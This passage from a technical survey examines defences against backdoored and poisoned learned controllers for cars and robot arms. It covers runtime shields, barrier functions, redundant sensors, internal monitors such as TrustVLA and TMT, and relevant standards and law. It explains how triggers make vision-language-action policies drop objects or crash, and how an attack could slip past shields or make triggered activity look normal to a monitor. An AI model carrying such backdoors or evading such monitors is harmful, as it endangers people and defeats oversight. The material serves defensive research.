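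In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show that engineers don't have to verify the backup controller in advance. Instead, software checks each of the backup's plans while the machine is running, and the machine can always fall back on the last plan that passed. In one case study, groups of simulated F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, although the networks sometimes output unsafe commands. Even a backdoored backup therefore couldn't cause a collision, provided that the checking software and its model of the aircraft are correct.

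The difficult part is deciding when to switch to the backup controller, according to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022). Its monitor calculates every position the car could soon reach, and switches if any of them overlaps with an obstacle or a position another vehicle could reach.

### Shields that plan ahead

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) calculate the shield in advance. They treat safety as a game in which the machine picks actions and its surroundings respond in the worst way a simplified model allows. Software finds every state that is recoverable however the surroundings respond. The shield then allows an action only if every possible response leaves the machine in one of those states.

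One example is a shield for a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and has to stay open for at least three seconds, so opening it can add 6 litres before it can close again. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace unsafe actions after the policy has chosen them. Replacing actions works with a finished policy, so a buyer could add such a shield to a policy from an untrusted supplier.

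The guarantee holds only if the model of the surroundings is correct. In the game, the shield wins automatically if the surroundings do something that the model rules out, so the shield is not designed to handle such cases. This is reasonable for a water tank, but it is a weakness if an attacker controls part of the surroundings, such as the car ahead, and can look for moves that the model leaves out.

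### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function allows a shield to correct the policy gradually instead of switching to a backup. The function h(x) measures the safety margin in state x. It is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For a car heading towards a stationary obstacle at distance d, a suitable function is

h = d − v²/2b

where v is the speed and b is the maximum braking. This is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. The shield requires every action to satisfy

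dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which the action changes the margin, and it is negative when the margin shrinks. The right side is the fastest loss the shield allows, where α is a positive number the engineer chooses. The allowed rate of loss falls as the margin shrinks, and at h = 0 the margin may not shrink at all. If the car always loses margin at the maximum allowed rate, the margin after time t is h₀e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never reaches it.

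For this car, the condition limits the acceleration u to

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

At 30 m/s, with maximum braking of 7 m/s² and α = 1 per second, the car may hold its speed if it has a margin of 30 m. With a 10 m margin it must brake at 4.7 m/s² or more, and with no margin it must brake at the full 7 m/s². This setting is cautious, because with a 10 m margin the car could safely accelerate at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second if full braking followed. With α = 4 per second, the shield would allow that acceleration.

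If the policy's action breaks the condition, the shield finds the closest action that satisfies it. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out the theory and applies it to machines such as a robot walking across stepping stones.

### Shields for robot arms

Since 2025, researchers have built several shields of this kind for VLAs. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its shield as the first. A vision-language model names the object the arm is most likely to hit, and an object detector and depth cameras locate it. Software then draws an ellipsoid around the object and another around the robot's hand, and h is the distance between them. Hu, Liu and colleagues report that the shield improved π0.5's collision-avoidance rate by more than 50% in simulated LIBERO tasks with added obstacles.

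Hu and colleagues prove that the hand can't hit the obstacle if the system picks the right object and the ellipsoid encloses all of it. But before the software draws the ellipsoid, it discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the object's centre. This removes stray readings, but could also leave a handle or spout outside the ellipsoid.

A later shield, from *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), checks a whole action chunk at once and steered a real arm around a bottle. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) also applies the barrier condition to a series of future actions. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) and *VLPSA* (2026) aim to protect more of the robot than just its hand.

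Nobody appears to have tested any of these shields on a backdoored policy. The defences tested against backdoors, such as *TrustVLA* (2026), *PolicyGuard* (2026) and *TMT*, look for signs of the backdoor and don't limit where the machine can go. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues didn't run a conventional safety filter in their industrial-arm study, but they plausibly conclude that the triggers bypass such filters, because an arm can drop a screw without exceeding its physical limits.

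### A minimum following distance

For cars, a shield can use a published rule called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, wrote it at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, to turn the legal duty of care into formulas. A car that follows another must keep a gap of at least

d_min = [v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B]⁺

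v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at a rate of at most a during that time and then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. The superscript ⁺ again means a negative result counts as zero.

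The formula is well suited to guarding against backdoors because it already assumes that the rear car accelerates as hard as it can until it responds. If the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must brake by at least b after the response time. It then has enough room to avoid a collision, provided both cars stay within the assumed limits. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the distance rules for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars travelling towards each other.

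The rule can be applied to the ring-road attacks. Suppose that ρ is 0.1 s, a is 2 m/s², b is 3 m/s² and B is 6 m/s². These values are assumptions, though the clean controller did brake at 2.98 m/s² in the crash scene. In that scene, the automated car was moving at 3.99 m/s and the attacker at 2.23 m/s, so

d_min = 0.40 + 0.01 + 2.93 − 0.41 ≈ 2.9 m

The actual gap was 2.17 m. If both cars had approached at these speeds, the shield would have intervened about 0.4 seconds before the gap shrank to 2.17 m. Even allowing for the response time, the car would have been braking before it reached the trigger state.

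The same calculation for the other states that Wang and colleagues report gives mixed results:

| State | Automated car | Car ahead | Gap | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic on the ring | 3.8 m/s | 3.8 m/s | About 5 m | 1.9 m |
| Crash, one lane | 3.99 m/s | 2.23 m/s | 2.17 m | 2.9 m |
| Crash, two lanes | 3.80 m/s | 1.81 m/s | 2.08 m | 2.8 m |
| Crash, controller with a penalty on large weights | 3.38 m/s | 2.20 m/s | 2.78 m | 2.1 m |
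| Congestion attack, braking | 3.99 m/s | 3.64 m/s | 13.45 m | 2.2 m |
| Congestion attack, accelerating | 3.16 m/s | 2.19 m/s | 12.99 m | 1.8 m |

The shield would not intervene in normal traffic. For the controller with a penalty on large weights, the trigger state satisfies the rule, so the shield would act only after the trigger. If the car then accelerated at 2 m/s², the gap would become too short under the rule in about 0.2 seconds, early enough for the shield to prevent the crash. But this car reportedly crashed one second after the trigger. If that time is exact and the attacker held a steady speed, the car must have accelerated at about 3.2 m/s². This exceeds the 2 m/s² limit that the shield assumes, so the shield would also have to enforce that limit.

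The results also depend on the assumed braking rate. If the automated car could brake at 5 m/s², the minimum gap in the one-lane crash would be only 1.75 m. The trigger state would then count as safe, and the shield would again have to prevent the crash after the trigger.

### A jam that breaks no rule

In the congestion attack, the gaps are about six and seven times the minimum. The backdoored controller brakes at 2.1 m/s², which only increases its distance from the car ahead. The rule already requires the driver behind to leave enough room for the car ahead to brake at up to 6 m/s². A traffic jam can therefore form even when every vehicle obeys the rule.

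A stricter rule is hard to write. A ban on hard braking with a clear road ahead would block this attack, but the shield would have to detect reliably that the road was clear. The jam is also a pattern across all the vehicles on the ring, most of which the automated car can't sense, rather than a state of the car itself. Engineers could instead limit how far the policy may depart from a simple hand-designed controller like the one that Stern and colleagues used to remove traffic waves. That would probably work, but tightening the limit reduces the benefit of using a learned policy.

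### Does a shield make a backdoor harmless?

The claim that it does rests on four premises:

1. Engineers can describe every harm as a set of states to avoid.
2. The attacker hasn't compromised what the shield senses.
3. The backup can always recover.
4. The shield intervenes rarely enough for users to tolerate it.

A wrong task is harder to describe as a state than a collision, which depends on positions and speeds. In a demonstration in *TMT*, a real robot arm was instructed to put a carrot in a pot. With an eggplant in view as the trigger, the arm picked up a knife and moved it towards the middle of the workspace. A shield against collisions would not stop this movement unless something was in the way.

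The shield of Hu and colleagues would also let an arm drop whatever it was holding. Its condition depends on the positions of the hand and the obstacle, which don't change when the gripper opens, so the closest safe action always keeps the policy's gripper command. Engineers could add a rule that the gripper may open only when the object is resting on something. A rule against putting an object in the wrong container, an example from Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, is much harder to write because the same movement is correct for a different instruction. The shield would need its own large model to interpret the instruction and the scene, like the judges that check written plans, and engineers couldn't verify that model the way they can verify a braking rule.

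The premise about sensing holds on the ring road, where the trigger consists of true speeds and a true gap. It fails if the shield relies on a backdoored perception system. For example, if a backdoored detector shrank the bounding box of the car ahead so that its rear appeared 1.5 m further away, the 2.17 m gap would look like 3.67 m and satisfy the rule. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) guides its shield with attention, the internal weights that determine which parts of the input a model draws on. If those weights come from a backdoored VLA, they could be wrong just when the trigger appears. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking for missing signals and for values outside a reasonable range, but the false 3.67 m reading would pass both checks.

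Recovery depends on how other road users behave. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that no car can rule out every accident and that their proof fails if the car ahead brakes harder than B. An attacker in that car can do so deliberately. At 30 m/s, the values used above require a gap of 80 m. If the attacker brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 6, the car behind needs 99 m if it accelerates during its response time and then brakes at 3 m/s². With a gap of 80 m, it hits the attacker's stopped car at about 10.6 m/s (38 km/h). Engineers could assume a higher B, but if they assumed that the car ahead could stop instantly, the minimum gap would be 155 m, and traffic couldn't flow normally.

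The backup also needs a safe state to return to. A car can usually stop and an aircraft can circle, but no backup can catch a cup after the gripper has opened, so a shield has to keep the gripper from opening.

Frequent interventions can lead users to disable a shield. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. The developers therefore measured how late pilots would pull up on their own, and concluded that an intervention wouldn't be a nuisance if less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid the ground.

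An attacker can also exploit the interventions. If the shield returns control as soon as the danger has passed, a trigger that is still in view can set off the same action again. In the traditional Simplex design, the backup never returns control once it takes over (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, *Neural Simplex Architecture*, 2019), so a single triggered action could put a machine out of service. Small corrections can also leave a robot stuck, because they may keep it safe beside an obstacle without ever giving it a way around (*Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026). On the ring road, the 3 m/s² braking that prevents the crash is stronger than the braking that restarted the traffic waves, so even a successful intervention might cause a jam.

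A log of a shield's interventions could help an investigator identify a backdoor's trigger. Auto GCAS records every activation, and a similar log for a robot could show that the shield kept intervening near the same object. The log is most useful if the policy rarely needs the shield otherwise. In one of the training methods that Alshiekh and colleagues describe, the policy proposes an unsafe action, the shield replaces it, and the policy receives the reward for the replacement. The policy therefore never learns to avoid unsafe actions, and the log would also fill up with interventions unrelated to a trigger.

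## Redundant sensors and monitors inside the model

A shield can fail if it relies on a perception system that contains a backdoor. One remedy is to add a redundant sensor, such as a LiDAR alongside a camera, so that the machine has another way to detect the same obstacle. Another is a monitor that tracks the policy's internal activity and raises an alarm when that activity looks abnormal.

### Two channels and one trigger

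Suppose a camera channel misses an obstacle with probability 0.01 and a LiDAR channel misses it with probability 0.02. If the misses are independent, the probability that both channels miss it is

0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002

or one in 5,000. This assumes that the car brakes when either channel reports an obstacle, so it also brakes for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when the channels agree, it misses about 3% of obstacles, more than with either channel alone.

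A sensing system needs less testing if its channels fail independently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that engineers would otherwise have to check it on more than a billion hours of driving. With two independent channels and a target of one failure in 100 million, they need to show only that each channel fails less than once in 10,000. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the example of two cameras that each detect 85% of vehicles. If test results show that their failures are independent, both miss the same vehicle about 2% of the time.

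Networks often make the same mistakes even without a backdoor. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained simple image classifiers with different designs on separate data, and their errors still had a correlation of about 0.6. With a correlation of r, the probability that both channels miss is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For the camera and LiDAR above, r = 0.6 gives a joint miss rate of 0.0086, which is 43 times the rate for independent channels and almost as high as the camera's own miss rate. When Gottschalk and colleagues gave each network a different view of the same 3D object to imitate different sensors, the correlation fell but stayed above the level for independent channels.

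A backdoor can be a common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables several channels at once. Suppose two channels both miss an obstacle with probability 0.0002 when there is no trigger, and with probability 0.9 when the obstacle carries one. If one obstacle in a million carried the trigger, the average rate of double misses would rise only from 0.0002 to 0.0002009, which ordinary testing wouldn't reveal. The channels can therefore look independent in tests even though an attacker can usually make them fail together by placing the trigger on an obstacle.

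### What a poisoned dataset defeats

Using different sensors doesn't help much if their detectors learn from the same false labels. Suppose a dataset pairs camera images with LiDAR scans, and an attacker deletes the labels of all cars with a bag on the roof. A camera detector and a LiDAR detector trained separately on this dataset could both learn to miss these cars, because both sensors can detect the bag. A coloured sticker would probably defeat only the camera detector.

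Using several models doesn't help either if they all learn from the poisoned data. The traffic-cone attack, for example, worked on four differently designed lane detectors. Models from separate suppliers are more useful, because a defender can compare them. *Lie Detector* (2025) does this for image and vision-language models. Its search for triggers across models found the backdoors but also flagged up to 30% of clean models in some tests. Checking how each model reacted to fine-tuning removed these false alarms. The paper doesn't test the method on robot policies.

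Redundant training data offers more protection against poisoning. *COPA* (2022) splits recorded runs into separate parts, trains a policy on each part and combines the policies' choices. A poisoned run can corrupt only the policy trained on its part. Suppose 50 policies vote on an action, with 35 for braking and 15 for accelerating. Nine poisoned runs can change at most nine votes, so braking still wins by at least 26 to 24, whatever the trigger is.

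Splitting the demonstrations among several policies and having them vote leaves each policy with less to learn from. Huang and colleagues poisoned five of 500 demonstrations. Splitting those 500 among 50 policies would leave each with only ten. Voting is also harder to apply to continuous arm movements than to a short list of actions. And if every policy starts from the same backdoored model, splitting the later training data doesn't help.

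*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses noise during training to guarantee a minimum reward despite limited poisoning. On a simulated running robot, this protection reduced the average reward from 96.5 to between 83.4 and 90.5, depending on the amount of noise.

### Combining sensors or cross-checking them

Many vehicles combine their sensors in one network. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that these sensors are not independent channels, even though their fields of view may overlap. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) notes that combining sensors can also hide a fault, because the network may compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying it.

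Cross-checking keeps the detectors separate and compares their results. In the *BadFusion* attack, a camera patch shrank a car's box in the combined result. A separate LiDAR detector without a backdoor should have reported a full-sized car, and the disagreement would have revealed the problem. But there appears to be no published test of cross-checking against a backdoor.

The closest work covers attacks on the sensors. *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) describes a method that can identify up to n − 2 attacked sensors in a system with one LiDAR and n cameras. In a backdoor attack, however, the sensors usually record the scene correctly and the network misinterprets it. Checking the raw data would not reveal the attack, so the system has to compare the detectors' outputs.

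Agreement between sensors doesn't prove that an object is real. Khan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated an attack that makes a camera and a LiDAR report the same false object. Malicious code can also run inside the sensor, so *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) recommends protecting the LiDAR's software first and treating cross-checks as a secondary safeguard.

Fully independent second channels are typically uneconomic for a function as complex as automatic emergency braking, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). A simpler monitor can still catch some errors. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) describes one that checks the positions and speeds of detected objects against physical limits and a map of occupied space. If ordinary code builds that map from LiDAR points, poisoned training data can't corrupt it. The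 map could reveal a car that the main detector has missed, but not that the detector has labelled a pedestrian as a car.

### Watching a robot's internal activity

Many robot arms rely on cameras alone, with no second kind of sensor to check them against. A monitor can instead check the numbers the policy computes as it turns the camera image into movement. *TrustVLA* learns the normal pattern of these numbers from trigger-free runs. In two backdoored models, it found that the trigger made a measure of uncertainty nearly uniform across the image and drew the later layers' attention to a small region.

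When its score exceeds a threshold, *TrustVLA* covers small parts of the image in turn to find one whose removal returns the score to normal. It then fills that part in to match its surroundings, and the policy continues with the edited image. In simulation, the monitor detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered runs for BadVLA and all 2,000 for INFUSE, and it raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for each. With BadVLA's trigger in view, editing the image raised task success from zero to between 84.0% and 97.6%.

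Recovery was less reliable on a real arm:

| Task | No trigger, no defence | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, *TrustVLA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put strawberries in a bowl | 17 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Place and stack blocks | 28 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

In *When Attention Betrays*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) also erase suspicious image regions. On real robots, their method reduced the attack success rate from at least 90% to between 3% and 13%. With the method in place, one of the two models completed its proper task in an average of 74% of triggered trials. The method worked less well when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which fitted the scene, than when it was a chessboard pattern.

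In their industrial-arm study, Zhang and colleagues erase suspicious objects only from the background, so the defence could miss a trigger on a workpiece. The arm completed its task in all five triggered test runs, but they also counted the attack as successful in one, so the arm may have dropped the screw and picked it up again. On a small onboard computer, the defence reduced output from 32 to 29 task cycles in ten minutes.

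Some monitors don't need access to the policy's internal activity. *PolicyGuard* compares a reinforcement-learning agent's states and actions with those from clean runs. Across seven games, it scored a triggered step higher than a normal one about 86% of the time on average, so it would make many errors over a long run. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) checks for shifts in how often an agent chooses each action, but doesn't yet handle continuous actions such as steering.

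A monitor also has to check the input that carries the trigger. The trigger in *StepTrigger* (2026) is a pattern in a walking robot's foot-contact readings, so a defence that checks only camera images could miss it.

### Two scores for unfamiliar tasks

New tasks, like attacks, change a policy's internal activity, so a monitor could wrongly flag a new task as an attack. *TMT* uses a token score and a layer score to try to distinguish the two.

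The token score measures how unusual the policy's input is. Let X be the tokens that enter the main network and c the average of the tokens from the previous query. A separate network f learns from mixtures of X and random noise ε, and its target output is ε − X. When there is no noise in the mixture, f can't predict ε, which averages zero, so its best answer is −X. The score is

s₁ = |X + f(X, c)|² / Nd

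where N is the number of tokens and d is the number of values in each. The score should be low for inputs like those in the trigger-free runs.

The layer score measures whether the policy processes its input in the usual way. If H is the set of token values at one layer and H′ is the set at the next, another network g predicts the change between them:

s₂ = average of |g(H) − (H′ − H)/σ|²

Here σ adjusts for the usual size of the change, and the average covers only the tokens with the largest errors. TMT raises an alarm if either score exceeds a threshold set on trigger-free runs.

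The researchers trained both networks on trigger-free runs of three long LIBERO tasks and tested them on other tasks in the same suite. The policy was a backdoored OpenVLA-OFT in simulation:

| Attack | Triggered runs detected | Clean runs with a false alarm | Average delay | Detected by token score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 0 queries | 100% |
| GoBA | 83.4% | 8.57% | 0.28 queries | 0.57% |
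| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 5.68 queries | 15.2% |

The last column matters because TMT can't use the layer score until it has caught a triggered run on a familiar task with the token score. It then chooses the layer where that run differs most from normal. The detection rates are therefore for a monitor that has already caught the backdoor once. Before that, TMT would miss nearly all GoBA runs on unfamiliar tasks.

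The researchers compared TMT with ten other detectors, but they describe the comparison as post hoc. They didn't fix the analysis in advance, so their choices could have favoured TMT, their own method. On BadVLA, *TrustVLA* had the same detection and false alarm rates as TMT. But it detected only 18.0% of GoBA runs and 0.4% of DropVLA runs, and on GoBA it also raised false alarms in 50.9% of clean runs. Even when it could learn from all the tasks, it detected only 18.6% of GoBA runs and 10.0% of DropVLA runs. This suggests that it struggles with the kind of attack rather than with unfamiliar tasks.

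On a real arm, the researchers trained TMT on two tasks and tested it on two others, with 30 runs per test task. TMT detected every GoBA run without a false alarm. The other detectors' false alarm rates imply that there were 60 clean runs, so TMT's actual false alarm rate could still be about 5%. A general novelty detector that uses only the robot's state did equally well, so this test doesn't show that a monitor needs access to the model's internal activity.

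At the 8.57% false alarm rate in the GoBA test, a robot that did 50 tasks a day would raise about four false alarms a day. If one run in 10,000 contained a trigger, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

An attacker who controls training could also try to make triggered activity look normal. *TrustVLA* reports a small test of this, and the monitor still detected all 50 triggered runs at each of two settings. *TMT* doesn't report a similar test.

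### Repairing the policy

*TMT* also describes a way to remove a backdoor without a clean model. A frozen copy of the backdoored policy chooses actions in a trigger-free scene. The robot performs the same actions in an otherwise identical scene with the trigger, which produces pairs of observations. A second copy then learns to output the frozen copy's trigger-free action for both. If o is the normal observation, o⁺ is the one with the trigger, π is the frozen copy and π′ is the copy in training, then training minimises the average of

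|π′(o) − π(o)|² + |π′(o⁺) − π(o)|²

The first term preserves normal behaviour, and the second trains the policy to ignore the trigger. In simulation, task success with the trigger rose from less than 1% to between 92.2% and 95.5% for the three attacks. Success without the trigger changed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

A defender can't create the paired scenes without knowing the trigger. After an alarm, the owner could look for the trigger by recreating the scene in a safe area and removing objects one at a time until the robot behaved normally. Software could also cut the suspicious region out of the recorded images and paste it into clean ones. Neither method would help before the first detected attack, and pasting images wouldn't work for a trigger such as a starting pose.

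The repaired policy could also contain other backdoors. A defender who found one of *TrapVLA*'s four trigger phrases, for example, would have no paired examples for the other three. Training on clean data alone doesn't require knowing the trigger, but on the industrial arm the attack still succeeded in three or four of five runs afterward.

### From an alarm to a safe action

An alarm prevents harm only if

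detection delay + time to make the robot safe < time to harm

The simulated arm takes 0.05 seconds per movement. If the policy outputs eight movements per query, TMT's average delay is about 0.1 seconds for GoBA and 2.3 seconds for DropVLA. An arm takes more than 0.1 seconds to reach for the wrong object and carry it away, so a GoBA alarm could come in time. A DropVLA alarm would usually come after a dropped cup had hit the floor. These averages exclude the runs that TMT missed.

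Erasing the trigger takes time too. *TrustVLA* added an average of 13 to 21 milliseconds per query in most clean tests and 34 to 50 milliseconds in most triggered ones. It searched for the trigger in only 5% to 8% of the queries in those triggered tests. If the searches account for the extra time, each takes about 0.4 seconds. A real arm would have to hold still during the search or continue its planned movements.

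Continuing with an edited image can also be dangerous. If the trigger is a rider in a yellow helmet, erasing the trigger could remove the rider from the policy's input, which is what the *BadDreamer* backdoor does. Even if the trigger is harmless, the alarm is a reason to distrust the whole policy.

Stopping is usually safer for a robot arm, as long as it keeps its grip on anything it is holding. *TrustVLA* halts when it can't find a small region to erase. A car on a motorway can't safely stop in its lane, so it needs a backup controller and sensors that the backdoor can't affect. With a backdoor like BadVLA's, which only makes the robot fail, stopping after a correct alarm prevents uncontrolled movement but still gives the attacker part of what they wanted.

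## Safety standards and law on poisoned components

Carmakers usually assign faults, such as a broken sensor or a software mistake, to functional safety engineers, and attacks on the vehicle to security engineers. A backdoor is a problem for both teams, because an attacker tampers with the training, often before the vehicle exists, and the car later leaves its lane although every part works as built. The security team may never examine the training images, because they aren't part of the vehicle, and the safety team may never look for an attacker, because nothing has broken.

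The two fields also estimate risk differently. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, rates a hazard by the severity of the harm, how often the driving situation arises and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. For the most severe and least preventable harm, the rating runs from A in very rare situations to D in everyday ones, and a higher rating requires stricter development. Counting how often a situation arises makes sense for faults, because they aren't timed to coincide with danger. But an attacker can wait for a rare situation or create one, so its normal frequency is a poor guide to the risk of an attack.

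### Why test mileage can't exclude a backdoor

If a car fails at a rate of F per mile, the probability of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a test without failures:

F ≈ 3/n

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a self-driving fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. The fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years.

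Even 275 million miles would be weak evidence against a backdoor. In an email that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini points out that the calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. An attacker can violate that assumption by putting a trigger on the road after the test. If s is the share of miles on which the trigger is present, then

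F = (1 − s)F₀ + sF₁

where F₀ is the failure rate without the trigger and F₁ is the rate with it. In a test where s is zero, the result limits only F₀. F₁ could be anything, including certain failure.

A long test can help reveal a backdoor if the trigger is common enough to appear by chance. If the trigger appears on average once in a billion miles, the probability that a test of 275 million miles includes it at least once is 1 − e^(−0.275), or about 24%. After the cars are on sale, an attacker could place the trigger object at a junction that 500 of them pass every day.

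The formula is more useful when testers suspect a specific object. If a car meets that object 300 times without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1% per encounter. Testing 1,000 objects this way would take 300,000 encounters, which is feasible in a simulator. Testing every pair of them would take about 150 million encounters, and Han and colleagues used a pair of cones in a specific arrangement as their trigger.

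Retraining also changes the system, so strictly speaking the mileage count starts again with every update. Each new batch of training data gives attackers another opportunity to insert a backdoor. Developers therefore need evidence of where their data and models came from, as well as test results.

### Which rules are binding

Most of the relevant documents are voluntary, and some of the laws don't apply yet.

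| Document | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in vehicle electronics and software | Voluntary; second edition, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards in vehicles that have no fault | Voluntary; 2022 |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Vehicle cybersecurity engineering | Voluntary; 2021 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in vehicle safety | Voluntary; 2024, due for revision |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Safety of automated driving systems | Voluntary; 2025 |
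| UL 4600 | Safety arguments for autonomous products | Voluntary; third edition, 2023 |
| UN Regulation No. 155 | Vehicle cybersecurity | Binding in countries that apply it |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Automated driving systems | Draft, not yet in force |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Voluntary; 2025 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery, including robots | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
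| NIST AI 100-2 | Types of attack on machine learning | Voluntary; 2025 |

### Faults, limitations and attacks on vehicles

ISO 26262 requires carmakers and suppliers to agree on who does which safety work, and requires safety and security teams to communicate. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a lane detector can't read worn markings. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks.

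ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope, so it does not cover a backdoored lane detector. Engineers who didn't know about the attack would probably apply the standard anyway and treat the problem as a gap in the training data, because the detector would misread the road while its hardware and software ran normally, which is the kind of failure the standard covers.

ISO/SAE 21434 requires engineers to identify what an attacker could damage, work out possible attack paths and rate the risks. They must also assess suppliers' cybersecurity capabilities and agree with them on responsibilities. However, the standard covers the electronic systems in vehicles, so applying it to training images takes some interpretation.

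UN Regulation No. 155 turns similar duties into law. To get approval for a new type of vehicle, a carmaker must have a certified system for managing cybersecurity and show how that system handles risks from suppliers. The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024, but the United States doesn't apply it. The regulation's list of threats includes compromised parts or supplies, such as hardware or software engineered to enable an attack. A backdoored network from a supplier fits that description well, but a poisoned dataset fits less clearly because the attack becomes part of the vehicle's software only after the carmaker trains on the data.

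### Data as a safety issue

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), has the most detailed requirements for training data. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI and sets out a life cycle for datasets, from safety analysis and design to verification, validation and maintenance. Another chapter covers confidence in the software tools that developers use for training. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes this as a shift in focus from the implementation to the data and tools.

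The document's stated scope is limited to insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, and none of its chapter headings mentions security or poisoning. Someone who deliberately mislabels images creates a systematic error in the dataset, so a developer could reasonably include poisoning in the safety analysis. But a developer who looks only for honest mistakes could miss it. Those mistakes tend to follow patterns linked to bad light or hurried work, while an attacker can choose images that pass the usual checks.

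ISO/PAS 8800 also recommends redundancy and data augmentation, which means training on varied copies of the data. Like domain randomisation, augmentation may make both the model and a backdoor in it more robust.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* also objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component, such as a maximum error rate. It argues that this hasn't happened for cars that drive themselves under some conditions. A backdoored detector could meet even a good target, because a rare trigger barely changes the average error rate.

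ISO/TS 5083 covers complete automated driving systems and applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them in an annex. UL 4600 instead requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* notes that UL 4600 explicitly identifies adversarial vulnerabilities as a problem for neural networks. An assessor could use the safety case to ask why the developer trusts a dataset, which good test results would not explain.

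### The new UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Because countries certify vehicles in different ways, the rules are split into a global technical regulation, which countries implement through their own laws, and draft Regulation No. 185, which will govern approvals in countries that apply it.

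After its approval, Regulation No. 185 still had to be adopted to become law. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, it counts as adopted after six months, so the earliest adoption date is the end of January 2027.

According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service than on pass/fail tests. This approach is sensible given the limits of test mileage, and it allows for evidence about data suppliers. However, it also depends heavily on the manufacturer and the assessor, and if neither thinks of poisoning, an otherwise complete safety case could fail to address it. Experts were still revising the official guidance on the rules in September 2026,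 although GlobalAutoRegs describes the guidance as explanatory, with no new obligations.

### Industrial robots and machinery

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, which sets safety rules for robots and their workplaces, added cybersecurity requirements for threats that could affect a robot's safety, such as unauthorised access to its controller. The standard has no procedure for checking training demonstrations that someone else recorded.

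The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), comes closer to addressing poisoned components. It requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and to design control systems that withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Poisoned demonstrations are arguably a form of intentional corruption. But these rules mainly cover protecting the finished machine, which would not help if the policy was already corrupt when the manufacturer installed it.

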